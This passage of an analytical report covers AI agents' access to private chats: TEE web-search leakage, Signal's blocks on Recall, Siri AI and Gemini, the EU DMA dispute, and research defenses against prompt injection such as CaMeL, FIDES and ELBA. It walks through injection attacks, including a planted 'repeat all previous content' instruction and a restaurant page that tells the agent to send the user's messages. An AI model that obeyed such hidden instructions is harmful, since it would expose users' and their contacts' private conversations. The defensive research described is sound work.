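The argument doesn't hold for web search, which the same white paper describes. When a user asks the AI about something recent, a model in the TEE writes a search query based on the request and the relevant conversation. The TEE sends that query in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each request to five queries, but 500 characters is enough for a home address, a password and a sentence about Ana leaving her job.

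Web search can leak private details even without an attacker. If Ben asks which employment lawyers could help with the problem in his chat with Ana, the model may include her employer's name in the search query to get better results. An attacker's instructions on a web page could make the model put more private details into its next query. Those details would go to Meta and the search company rather than directly to the attacker, so web search is safer than letting the model open any address. But Meta is one of the parties that Private Processing is meant to keep out.

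Meta provides some protection by not attaching the user's identity to the queries and by letting users turn web search off. Users can also see each query, but only after the TEE has sent it. A query that contains a name or an address may identify someone even without an account attached.

The flaw in Venice's encryption shows how companies between a user and a TEE could also use prompt injection to read the user's messages. Venice resells inference from other providers' TEEs, and the key for encrypting the model's answer traveled outside the encrypted part of the request. KTibow, a security researcher, reported that someone inside Venice could replace that key with their own and read the answer. This would normally reveal only what the model wrote, but according to KTibow, Venice or Phala could also add an instruction to repeat all previous content, making the model copy the user's side of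 the conversation into its answer.

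## Who may shut the agent out

Trusted hardware protects messages only after an agent has collected them. An agent that can't read a chat can't leak it, wherever its model runs and whoever's instructions it follows. Blocking the agent's access is therefore the simplest remedy, but someone needs the power to do it. An app's developer can try to hide the app's content, a phone's owner can change the settings, and the maker of the operating system can grant or withhold access for everyone. In the EU, regulators can also order the maker to open its system to competitors' agents. It matters who blocks an agent, because doing so may protect a company from competition as well as keeping messages private.

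### How Signal blocked Recall

Microsoft gave developers no simple way to keep their apps out of Recall's pictures of the screen, so Signal used a form of copy protection. Windows lets a program mark its window as off-limits for capture, and streaming services use this to stop people from recording films. In May 2025, Signal's desktop app began marking its window this way by default on Windows 11. The window still looks normal on the monitor, but its contents don't appear in any screenshot, including Recall's.

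Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* that the block also covers disappearing messages, which Recall could otherwise keep in its database after Signal had deleted them. But Windows applies the mark to every program that captures the screen, so users couldn't take screenshots of their own chats unless they turned the protection off. The protection also interfered with the screen reader NVDA, so some blind users may have had to choose between hearing their messages properly and keeping them out of Recall.

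### The blocks on phones

Signal brought similar protection to phones on November 20, 2026. On iOS 27, the app blocks all screenshots while a new setting called "Block Siri AI" is on. When Pogorelec tried to take a screenshot, it showed only Signal's logo on a white background. This confirms that ordinary screenshots fail, but it is only indirect evidence about AI assistants because it doesn't test what an assistant receives when it reads the same screen.

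Signal chose a different method for Android. On many Android phones, an app that has disabled screenshots can't reliably detect when someone tries to take one, so Signal couldn't explain to users why their screenshots had failed. The app therefore waits until it detects an AI assistant trying to read the screen, then turns on its existing "Screen security" setting, which blocks capture. People who never use an assistant can still take screenshots. This protection is weaker than blocking capture all the time, because it works only on Android versions where Signal can detect the attempt, and an assistant that Signal fails to detect won't trigger it.

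Both blocks are on by default, so people only have to update the app, as Klosowski notes approvingly. The default matters because few users would look for a setting to block a feature they may not know they have.

Losing screenshots is a real drawback. Someone who receives threats may want a picture of them for the police, and many people use screenshots to pass on directions. Signal's iPhone setting can't block Siri's screenshots without also blocking the user's, so anyone who wants to take one has to turn the protection off and remember to turn it back on.

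The harm to blind users is less clear on phones than on Windows. Phone screen readers mostly use the text descriptions that apps provide, not a picture of the screen, so blocking screenshots should affect them less. But a blind person who asks Siri AI or Gemini to describe a photo in a Signal chat would probably lose that help, and the assistant may be the most useful accessibility tool on their phone.

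### What the blocks miss

Whittaker calls the remedy incomplete because it leaves an app's files exposed. It doesn't cover notifications either, although users can set Signal to leave message text out of them.

Macs have no equivalent protection. Signal can't reliably block screenshots there because Apple doesn't provide the documented tools it needs, according to Pogorelec. Signal advises people with macOS 27 to exclude the app in Siri settings. That setting applies only to Siri, not to Gemini on the Mac.

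The gap on Macs also weakens the protection on phones, because Signal delivers new messages to every device linked to an account. If Ben uses Signal on an iPhone and a Mac, Siri may be able to read Ana's latest message on the Mac even if it can't on the iPhone.

Blocking screenshots also doesn't stop third-party agents that use accessibility services, because they don't need screenshots. Starks (2026), in *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’*, notes that Signal's announcement followed reports that Meta's agent Muse had been able to read the text of Signal messages.

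### What the phone's owner can switch off

In January 2026, EFF launched a campaign called Encrypt It Already, which asked for a simple setting that would let users keep the operating system's AI out of a chosen app, even if they lost some features. The campaign mostly pressed technology companies to add or extend end-to-end encryption. For example, it asked Apple and Google to deliver the encryption they had promised for RCS, the successor to text messaging, according to MacRumors' *Apple Called Out in New 'Encrypt It Already' Campaign* (2026).

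Apple added such a setting, Excluded Apps, in iOS 27.2 in October. Klosowski wrote that EFF had found the earlier controls for Siri AI's access to apps "pretty confusing". *Signal blocks Siri AI and Gemini from reading your chats*, an article on VPNLab.io, cites EFF's explanation of the new setting. Siri AI can no longer read an excluded app, and its onscreen awareness stops working there. It also can't read out or answer the app's messages, so a driver who excludes a messenger loses hands-free replies.

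Apple's Excluded Apps setting can keep Siri out of an app without blocking the user's own screenshots, because the operating system can tell Siri's requests apart from a person pressing the buttons. Signal's "Block Siri AI" setting blocks both, and is necessary only because Apple hasn't given developers the same control. An iPhone user who has excluded Signal could, in principle, turn off "Block Siri AI" and take screenshots again without letting Siri in. This depends on Apple's setting working as described and on the user finding it in Apple's menus, which Signal's block doesn't require.

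On Android, the owner's controls are spread over several settings, and many of them cover a feature in all apps at once.

| Switch | Who sets it | What it stops | Can it single out one app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal's "Block Siri AI" on iOS 27 | Signal, unless the user turns it off | All screenshots of Signal | It covers only Signal |
| Signal's "Screen security" on Android | Signal, when it detects an assistant, or the user | Screen capture of Signal | It covers only Signal |
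| Apple's Excluded Apps | The user | Siri AI reading the app or answering its messages | Yes |
| Gemini's switches for screen text and screenshots | The user | Gemini reading the display when someone asks about it | No |
| Gemini's connected apps | The user | Gemini using a direct link to an app | Yes |
| Gemini's Utilities extension | The user | Gemini reading and answering notifications | Not through the extension itself |
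| Android's accessibility permission | The user | A third-party agent reading and operating other apps | No, only one agent |

A user can't set Gemini's screen switches to let it explain recipes on the screen but never look at a private chat. The chat's protection then depends on whether its developer has built a block like Signal's. Accessibility permission has the same problem.

Gemini's activity setting affects what Google keeps but doesn't stop Gemini from reading anything, so it isn't one of these controls. With activity off, Google still stores chats briefly. Google promised in its documentation that nobody would review these chats or use them to improve its models, but EFF considered this an internal policy with no technical limit behind it.

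### What Signal asks of the system makers

Whittaker demands that Apple, Google and Microsoft give developers an easy, documented way to opt their apps out of AI access without damaging what the apps are for. The opt-out would have to cover the screen, files, notifications and every other route through the operating system. Whittaker also demands that the companies publish proper specifications of how their agents access and process data.

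The opt-out would be much less useful without the specifications, because Signal's developers can't block a route they haven't found, and they couldn't check that an opt-out worked without knowing what it was supposed to stop. Whittaker adds that running agents in trusted hardware wouldn't meet either demand, because the companies would still decide how much privacy to guarantee.

Apple would have little reason to call a developer opt-out technically impossible, because its Excluded Apps list already blocks Siri from chosen apps. Apple could put an app on that list from the start if the developer declares that it should be excluded. Google and Microsoft would have to build something comparable.

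The companies have made no public commitment that would satisfy Signal. None of the three gave Starks a comment on the day of the announcement. Whittaker was "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple, among others, were talking with Signal about how their systems should treat privacy-sensitive apps. She hoped to share more soon.

### When a refusal works against the user

Letting Signal opt out of agent access would raise few suspicions, because Signal is run by a nonprofit and has no AI assistant to promote. But every other developer would get the same power. A messaging company with its own assistant could block rival assistants and cite privacy as the reason. An online shop could block agents that compare its prices with a competitor's. Both could describe the risks truthfully and still be acting mainly in their own interest.

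Users also have a strong claim to their own data. Someone who can't remember where a friend suggested meeting may want an agent to search several years of chats, and may fully understand the risk. *No Siri AI in EU* (2026), a collection of commentary on the dispute over Siri, quotes Kyle Howells on Apple's caution: "They are worried about protecting my data. But it's MINE." Howells was objecting to an operating system's maker, but a user could say the same to an app's developer.

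EFF asked for a switch that users control, while Signal demanded that developers have the choice, without specifying whether users could reverse it. Signal's current blocks suggest a reasonable compromise because they are on by default but users can turn them off. The default keeps an assistant from reading chats before anyone notices it.

The compromise has weaknesses. The user would still choose for everyone else in the chat, and an agent's maker could keep asking until the user gave in. A company could make its setup screens much more persuasive than a warning buried in a messenger's settings. Still, giving every developer a final veto would be worse for people who depend on agents, particularly disabled users.

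Operating system makers have the most power to shut an agent out. Apple can let Siri AI search messages and control apps while denying a rival assistant comparable access, even if the phone's owner prefers the rival. The EU is trying to limit that power.

### Why EU iPhones don't have Siri AI

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that places special duties on "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies access to the operating system features that its own products use. According to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, a company that breaks the DMA can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20% for repeated infringements.

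On the Commission's reading, if Siri AI can read messages and act in other apps, rival assistants must be able to do so too. On June 8, 2026, the day it introduced Siri AI, Apple announced that it would not release the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's new software. EU users could still have it on Macs and the Vision Pro headset. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that the gatekeeper rules don't cover those systems. Siri AI is also unavailable on Apple Watches in the EU because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it.

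Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) describes the alternative the company offered, an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that it had designed to let other assistants use the same capabilities as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026), the proposal would have protected privacy by limiting the data assistants could access.

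The Commission rejected Apple's account. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the decision to withhold Siri AI was Apple's alone, as Il Sole 24 Ore reported, and that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from introducing new products. He said Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months from its duty to let competitors in, and that the Commission had refused. He also said Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met the EU's own privacy and security standards, according to *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

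Apple says the Commission accepted none of its proposals, and the Commission says it refused a delay. These statements may both be true, and neither shows that the Commission rejected the idea of an intermediary. *No Siri AI in EU* reports that a Commission official later told the Financial Times that Apple had provided no concrete proposal or details of how the Trusted System Agent would work. Apple says it gave regulators its plans and a technical proposal six months before the announcement. Without seeing that proposal, outsiders can't tell whether it was too vague to assess or the Commission dismissed it too quickly.

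### Whether an intermediary could work

Howells raised a practical difficulty with Apple's idea. Suppose a user asks a rival assistant for directions to the place where a friend suggested swimming. If the assistant can't read the messages, it has to ask Apple's intermediary to search them and return only the answer. Finding the place is the difficult part, and the rival can be no better at it than Apple's software allows.

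That limitation protects privacy, because the rival would learn only the name of a beach from the chat. But it would poorly serve a user who had chosen the rival because it understood messages better than Siri. Apple would also control what every competitor could do. It could partly answer this objection by making Siri AI use the same intermediary, so that any restriction harmed its own assistant equally. Developers could then trust Apple more, because it would have a reason to make the intermediary work well.

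### What Apple's security argument supports

Apple argues that the Commission's reading of the law would force it to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a device, including the ability to send messages, make purchases and act in any app without the user's ongoing oversight. It points out that researchers have hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, called the Commission's demand "a very risky experiment" on tens of millions of users.

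The attacks on Copilot and on browser agents show that the danger is real. But Siri AI also reads private messages and takes in content from strangers. Cory Birdsong, another commentator in *No Siri AI in EU*, asked how Apple could call its own assistant secure when nobody had a reliable defense against prompt injection. Apple emphasizes that it processes data on the device or in its protected cloud, but that doesn't answer Birdsong's question.

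A better argument for Apple is that each additional agent gives attackers another target, and Apple can fix Siri but not a competitor's assistant. Data would also go to more companies, some with weaker protections. These risks are a good reason to test rival agents and limit what they can reach, but a much weaker reason to let Siri AI have the market to itself for 18 months.

*No Siri AI in EU* also points out that Apple already lets people install mail apps with AI features. Those apps may get access to the user's whole account on the mail server, which is more than an assistant would need to search messages already on the phone. The comparison works well for mail and calendars, which users can already let apps access, but not for chats in other apps. No other third-party iPhone app can read a Signal conversation, so giving rivals that ability would create a new risk.

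### The decision on Android

The Commission has gone further with Google. It opened proceedings on January 27, 2026, to specify what Google must do for competing AI services on Android, which about 60% of the EU's mobile users have. It published draft measures in April and a final decision on July 16. The decision is binding but can be challenged in court. Because such proceedings only clarify a duty, they can't themselves lead to a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

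The decision covers 11 features. Rival assistants will be able to respond to a spoken wake word, search data that apps have stored on the phone, see the screen, use actions that apps declare and operate apps in the background as Gemini does. Google must also make several of its own apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Messages, available to these assistants through the operating system. Most of this must be ready in Android 18, by August 1, 2027.

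Google opposes the decision, warning that giving outside apps deep permissions would bypass security safeguards and could end in disaster (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Apple makes much the same argument, and the same reply applies here, since Gemini already has those permissions.

In response to the security concern, the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* says that users will decide which assistants to install and which features each may use. EU laws on data protection and the security of digital products continue to apply. For five especially sensitive features, including operating other apps and searching their stored data, Google may also require assistants to meet security and privacy standards. Both Google and independent bodies would certify assistants.

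User choice can't provide much of the protection needed. Users may reasonably choose a company by its reputation, but they can't tell how well its assistant resists hidden instructions. Even specialists need time and skill to find that out. Data protection law gives people rights against a careless company, but those rights may help only after their messages have leaked. Certification is therefore the most important safeguard.

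### Who checks the rivals

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, objects that certification puts Google in charge of admitting its own competitors. Google, or an authority it approves, would judge whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". This is a sensible aim, but it doesn't set a clear standard for passing. Google may also suspend a certified assistant on consistent evidence of practices that could cause users serious and immediate harm. The five restricted features include most of what makes an assistant useful, so a rival without certification could hardly compete with Gemini.

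The analysis also finds a contradiction with an earlier decision about Apple, on devices such as headphones and smartwatches. In that decision, the Commission held that a gatekeeper couldn't choose at its own discretion which companies benefit from Article 6(7), or exclude companies because it didn't trust them. Apple therefore had some reason in June to fear that it would have to admit almost anyone. The Android decision, five weeks later, made that fear less convincing because it showed that the Commission will accept security checks on agents, though the decision binds only Google.

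Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission more likely made the change because it sees agents as riskier than headphones. That would be a sound reason to treat them differently. Google still has a conflict of interest, which independent testers could reduce if they applied the same published tests to Gemini. Outsiders will have less information for judging Google's conduct than they would have had under the draft, because Google no longer has to provide public versions of most of its progress reports unless the Commission asks.

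The decision is better for a messenger like Signal on some routes than on others. Rival assistants may search an app's stored data or use its declared actions only if both the app and the user opt in. For screen automation and screen-based suggestions, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. It treats live access to the screen, microphone and camera as a separate feature, which isn't among the five that require certification. Rivals get that access under the same conditions of user consent and awareness as Google.

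The principle of equal access does not require an app to admit any agent. If Google gave developers an opt-out that applied to Gemini and its competitors alike, rivals would still have the same access as Google. An opt-out would conflict with the principle if it exempted the system maker's own assistant or let developers block some agents and not others. Signal's demand is therefore compatible with the EU's aim, provided that an opt-out applies to every agent.

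### Where the dispute stands

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's head of technology policy, Henna Virkkunen, discussed Siri AI in a video call on June 30 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In mid-August, Lefebvre reported that Apple still had no clear timetable for Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU.

Apple promised in its June announcement to keep working to bring the features to Europe, but Joswiak said in an interview that no engineers were currently working on a solution. The writer John Gruber argues that Apple has little commercial reason to hurry, because Google is subject to the same law and customers would face the same problem on Android. Meanwhile, iPhone users in the EU are left with the old Siri.

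They also get some privacy from it. Under Apple's plan, EU users get Siri AI on Macs, where Signal can't block it, but not on iPhones, where Signal can.

Google's certification deadlines come before the new features. It must publish draft terms by February 1, 2027, and final terms by May 1, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take up to four weeks. The draft will give the first view of how Google proposes to test an agent's resistance to hidden instructions.

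## Redesigning isolation for agents

Blocking an agent from a chat protects the chat, but it also prevents the agent from doing anything useful with it. The alternative is to let the agent read the chat and limit what it can do with the contents. The app sandbox doesn't set that limit, because the user has already given the agent access to the chat. Several research groups have therefore built agents with internal boundaries between the text an agent reads and the actions it takes. The best of these designs stop every attack in their tests but also fail many ordinary tasks.

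### Confining the process

The usual way to contain a risky program is to run it under its own user account, in a virtual machine, or in a container, which limits its access to the computer's files and network. Microsoft's agent workspace for Windows, for example, gives an agent a separate account and desktop. An agent confined like this can't rewrite system files or open folders that nobody shared with it.

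Confinement protects much less against misuse of the authority the user has given the agent over mail, messages and payments. An agent that can send mail from inside a container can send the user's private mail to a stranger. The container handles this theft like any other connection to the mail service, and blocking that connection would make the agent useless for mail.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* describes May 2026 tests of 16 attacks on four open-source agents. Each attack was designed to test a protection that operating systems have had for decades. The attacker could either send the agent messages or supply an add-on for it. An attack counted as successful if it worked within three tries.

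| Agent | Design | Attacks that worked | Attacks that didn't apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten for security | 7 | 4 |
| Nanobot | As little code as possible | 7 | 1 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a container | 11 | 0 |

Comparing NemoClaw with OpenClaw shows roughly what the container adds. The container stopped five attacks, including ones that rewrote the agent's own code, read a secret from the user's home folder or opened arbitrary web addresses. It didn't stop an outsider from making the agent message somebody else or reveal what another user had told it. Those were the only two attacks that worked on all four agents, and neither requires breaking out of a container.

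The main tests used an open-weight model and mostly default settings, so a careful owner with a stronger model might do better. When the researchers ran IronClaw on GPT-5.5, it blacked out the other user's secret but still sent the unwanted message. They recommend giving each tool call its own context with only the data it needs, which none of the four agents did.

### Permissions that end with the task

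Most permissions on a phone last until the user withdraws them. In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should start with no permissions and receive a narrow, revocable set for each task. Each permission would be a capability, the kind of token that Hardy preferred for his compiler, and would specify a destination, a type of data and a purpose. For the dinner errand, the agent might get permission to read one group chat, open one restaurant's website and submit one booking. These permissions would expire once it had booked the table.

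The agent couldn't issue these capabilities to itself. A separate program would check every request the agent made to the outside world and apply rules from a control system that the agent couldn't reach. An agent that followed instructions from a hostile web page would still have only the permissions granted for the dinner task. Tran and colleagues propose this design without test results and leave open how finely to divide the permissions.

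Progent, a 2025 system, uses a similar idea. A language model writes rules for the task, and ordinary software checks each tool call against them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on part of AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks with planted attacks. Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to fool its rule-writing model did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

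With the protection, the agent completed 27% of its tasks under attack instead of 45%, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to the model. Narisetty and colleagues used a small model that performed poorly even without the defense, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest agents. The researchers work for a company that is building security tools of this kind.

Even a well-chosen permission can let an agent tell an approved recipient too much. A rule that allows the agent to contact a restaurant, for example, doesn't control what it writes in the booking. Tran and colleagues recognize this limit and would add checks based on Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, which consider who is sending what kind of information to whom, about whom and on what terms. Software can easily check the recipient, but deciding whether a sentence contains medical information takes judgment,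 so part of the checking would again depend on a language model.

### Splitting up the dangerous combination

Willison's "lethal trifecta" suggests the simpler rule of removing any one of its three parts, which should prevent the theft. In October 2025, Meta adopted a similar principle, which it called the Rule of Two. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a single session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision.

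The dinner errand needs all three, but a developer could divide it into two sessions. In the first, the agent reads the chat, reports that everyone can come on Thursday, and stops. The second session starts with an empty context window, to which only the day and the number of guests are added. The agent then opens the restaurant's website and books the table. If the page contains an instruction to include the user's recent messages, the agent has no messages to include.

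Mail is much harder to divide. An agent that reads and answers it has all three properties from the start, so someone has to supervise it. An agent with only two of the properties can also do harm. Without private data, it could still read a hostile page and spend the user's money on the wrong thing.

The Rule of Two is easy to apply because nobody has to track where a particular sentence came from. Without that tracking, though, the rule treats an agent that takes one harmless word from a chat the same as an agent that copies the whole chat. Information flow control labels the data itself to try to tell these cases apart.

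### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines such labels with a division of work between two models that Willison had proposed in 2023. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, two of whom also worked on the original, describe the division. An errand runs like this:

1. A model called the planner receives the user's request and a list of tools. It writes a complete program for the task before the agent has read any messages or web pages.
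2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line needs something from a message or a web page, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter stores the answer under a name such as "evening". The planner can refer to it by that name but never sees what it contains.
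5. The interpreter labels each value with its source and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy, and it blocks the call or asks the user if the check fails.

Hidden instructions can still fool the quarantined model, but they can't add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing it before the agent opened the page. They can change the data that an existing step sends, so CaMeL also needs the labels.

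Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give exact rules for such labels in FIDES, Microsoft's design. Every value is either trusted or untrusted, and has a set *R* of permitted readers. If the agent makes a value *z* out of *x* and *y*, then *z* is untrusted if either of them is, and only people who may read both may read *z*:

*R(z)* = *R(x)* ∩ *R(y)*

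The agent may send *z* only if every recipient is in *R(z)*. The check doesn't use a language model, so an attacker can't bypass it with persuasive text.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL running on OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an agent without defenses. None of the injection attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. The model had to read and write about 2.8 times as much text with CaMeL, which is a moderate increase for that much protection.

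Dividing the work between two models could also help with encrypted chats. Foerster and colleagues point out that the planner can be a company's large model, which never receives private content, while a smaller open model reads the screen on the user's device. If an agent handled a Signal chat this way, the company would receive the user's request but not the messages. The request might still reveal something, and the smaller model would have to be good enough to interpret the chat.

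### The dinner under labels

Suppose the user asks the agent to find the evening that suits all four people in the dinner chat, book a table, and tell the restaurant anything it needs to know about the guests. The restaurant's page again contains a hidden instruction to include the user's recent messages with the booking. Under rules like those in FIDES, the plan and its labels might look like this:

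| Step | Result | Trusted? | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the chat | The messages | No | The four guests |
| 2. The quarantined model picks one of the next seven evenings | Thursday | No | The four guests |
| 3. Open the restaurant's page | The page | No | Anyone |
| 4. The quarantined model reads the messages and the page, and writes a note for the restaurant | The note | No | The four guests |
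| 5. Send the restaurant the evening and the note | Depends on the check | | |

At step 4, the quarantined model follows the page's instructions and copies the chat into the note, but nothing has left the agent yet. At step 5, the interpreter blocks the booking because the restaurant isn't one of the note's permitted readers. The interpreter doesn't have to detect the attack to block it, so clever wording wouldn't have helped the attacker.

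If the page had not been deceptive, the note might have said that one guest was allergic to nuts. The interpreter would block that note too, because it also came from the chat and would have the same label. Even the word "Thursday" has this label, so strict rules would stop the agent from telling the restaurant which evening to book.

Developers can use FIDES to avoid the problem with the evening by limiting the quarantined model's answer to a fixed set of choices and letting such answers through. A choice among seven evenings carries at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8, bits of information, far too little to reveal a chat. A note in free text could contain much of the conversation, so the agent would have to show it to the user and ask for approval. This is a good use of the user's attention, because the user sees only one short text and the name of its recipient.

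The policy matters as much as the labels. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) uses a looser rule for tools that send data. Data may leave if its recipients are permitted readers, or if the planner decided to make the call before reading anything untrusted. The booking meets the second condition because it was in the original plan, so the note would go out with the stolen chat in it unless the developer had also required the note's text to be trusted. The looser rule is convenient for users who want to share data, but a poor choice for a free-text field on a stranger's form.

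### FIDES and its successors

CaMeL's planner can't change the plan in response to what the agent reads. FIDES is more flexible because its planner chooses one step at a time. The planner receives trusted results directly and can request to open a hidden value. Once a value is opened, the planner's context counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks actions that require a trusted context.

In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 of AgentDojo's attacks worked on a basic agent. FIDES without its policy checks still let 21 through, so hiding text from the planner wasn't enough. With the checks on, none succeeded. The checks interfered most with banking tasks, many of which require the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as paying a bill. FIDES is designed to block these tasks because the fact that an instruction came from a file isn't enough to distinguish a real bill from an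 attack.

Two successors from 2026 improve on different parts of this design. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives the planner the policy so that it can look for a route that complies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system built at the University of California, San Diego, that checks the programs the agent writes.

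An agent in ELBA must write its actions in Haskell, a programming language whose type checker can reject forbidden kinds of action before the program runs. ELBA tracks labels with an existing software library. When an agent needs to read untrusted text, it can start a sub-agent to do so. Once the sub-agent has read the text, its rights drop to those of the text's source. Unlike CaMeL's quarantined model, which never has any tools, the sub-agent can still use the tools its reduced rights allow. The main agent receives the result in a sealed, labelled form and keeps its own rights.

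| Design | Test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo under attack, o3 | None | 77% | 84% without defenses |
| FIDES | AgentDojo's four areas, GPT-4o | None | 41–59% without an attack | 70–99% for a basic agent |
| Prudentia | AgentDojo without an attack, o3-mini, no help from the user | Not measured in this test | 59% | 50% for FIDES |
| ELBA | AgentDojo's Slack tasks, four newer models, worst-case attacks | None of 735 per model | 40–48% | 67–76% with the policy off |

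These figures come from different models and conditions, so they can't be used to rank the designs. In a direct comparison by Zhou and colleagues, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with the policies on. That makes ELBA the most promising of the four for getting work done, though the comparison covered only AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks.

Zhou and colleagues' attack tests are also more informative than most. The newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, resisted all 105 standard attacks even without a policy, so those attacks no longer show whether a defense works. The researchers therefore forced any sub-agent that read an injected instruction to carry it out. Up to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without the policy, depending on the model, but none succeeded with it, which suggests that the protection doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

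Most defenses haven't faced such a demanding test. Narisetty and colleagues note that twelve earlier defenses, which mostly relied on models to recognize or resist attacks, had excellent reported results against fixed sets of attacks. Researchers then adapted their attacks to each defense and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Fixed rules should be harder to beat than a model's judgment, but nobody has yet tested all these designs against equally determined attackers.

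### Tasks that change along the way

A plan written in advance works only if the planner can guess what will happen. Suppose the restaurant's website requires the user to confirm the booking with a code it has just emailed. The planner didn't expect this, so the program has no step for opening the mailbox. The request is also untrusted text, and an attacker would likewise ask the agent to fetch a secret from the user's mail.

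*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks of this kind, involving shopping, software projects and daily life. In each, the agent has to change its plan because of something it reads, and at least one outside instruction is helpful. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four main models, but no attack succeeded either. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53% of the tasks when it was not under attack, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded.

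*DRIFT* (2025) describes a compromise that also starts with a plan but can adjust its rules during the task. It completed 30–37% of the AgentDyn tasks with the three commercial models, while 1–3% of attacks succeeded. Some researchers helped create both DRIFT and AgentDyn, but DRIFT's lead over CaMeL is still plausible because CaMeL can't adapt during a task.

CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn, where Li and colleagues made every task depend on replanning. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks do. Everyday use probably lies in between, so CaMeL wouldn't necessarily fail every real task. The main tests also used models that were already old in 2026, and didn't include FIDES, Prudentia or ELBA, which can all react to what they read.

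Agents that operate apps through the screen need even longer plans, since the planner has to prepare for windows and buttons it can't see. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie banner covering the page. The average plan grew to 213 lines of code, versus 52 for AgentDojo, and about half of its steps were fallbacks that never ran. On tasks that an undefended Claude agent could do, the protected version succeeded 28% of the time on the first attempt and 57% of the time within five attempts.

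A fixed plan also leaves the agent open to deception. A misleading picture on the screen can't add a new action, but it can push the agent into the wrong branch of its plan. Labels are little help here, because the same click might close a banner or follow an advertisement. COBRA, a design described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), limits which branches and values the agent may use and enforces those limits where the agent contacts other services. This requires an approved description of each service, which many services may not have.

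### Wrong labels and hidden leaks

All of these designs assume that the labels are right. The user's request normally counts as trusted, so any text the user pastes into it from a website does too. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed version of FIDES also treats data as trusted by default if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer, although it would block more tasks until someone added the missing labels.

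Researchers can avoid this problem in tests because they know where the attacks are. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real company doesn't have a list of the fields that attacks will use. In a group chat, even a correct sender's name can mislead, since a friend may forward a stranger's message without reading it closely.

The labels also protect less than end-to-end encryption is meant to. Suppose an agent opens a clinic's website only if a chat mentions an illness. No text from the chat reaches the clinic, so the check on readers passes, but the visit itself reveals that the chat mentioned an illness. Under the definition of encryption, an outsider shouldn't be able to learn even that. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such indirect leaks in their own system. Costa and colleagues chose not to prevent this kind of leak in FIDES,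 because doing so would let the agent do almost nothing visible to outsiders after reading a secret.

A hostile email can cause harm without any forbidden action, by making the quarantined model write a false summary that the user may act on. CaMeL doesn't try to prevent this.

Even so, labels could give the other people in a chat some protection that ordinary permissions don't. If a message from Ana is labeled as readable only by the chat's members, Ben's agent can't send it to anyone else unless Ben approves, and Ana doesn't have to answer a prompt about an agent she doesn't use.

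### Users who approve everything

When a label blocks something useful, these systems usually ask the user, which brings back the problem of prompts that users don't read. Zhou and colleagues mention that Claude Code often asks people to approve long chains of commands.

Labels can reduce how often an agent asks the user for approval, because it doesn't have to ask about actions the policy already allows. Kolluri and colleagues argue that tests should count this as a benefit. In their trials with o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24% of AgentDojo's tasks without interrupting the user. FIDES completed 50% and Prudentia 59%. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed almost as many tasks as FIDES with about half as many approvals (19 in total, compared with 37).

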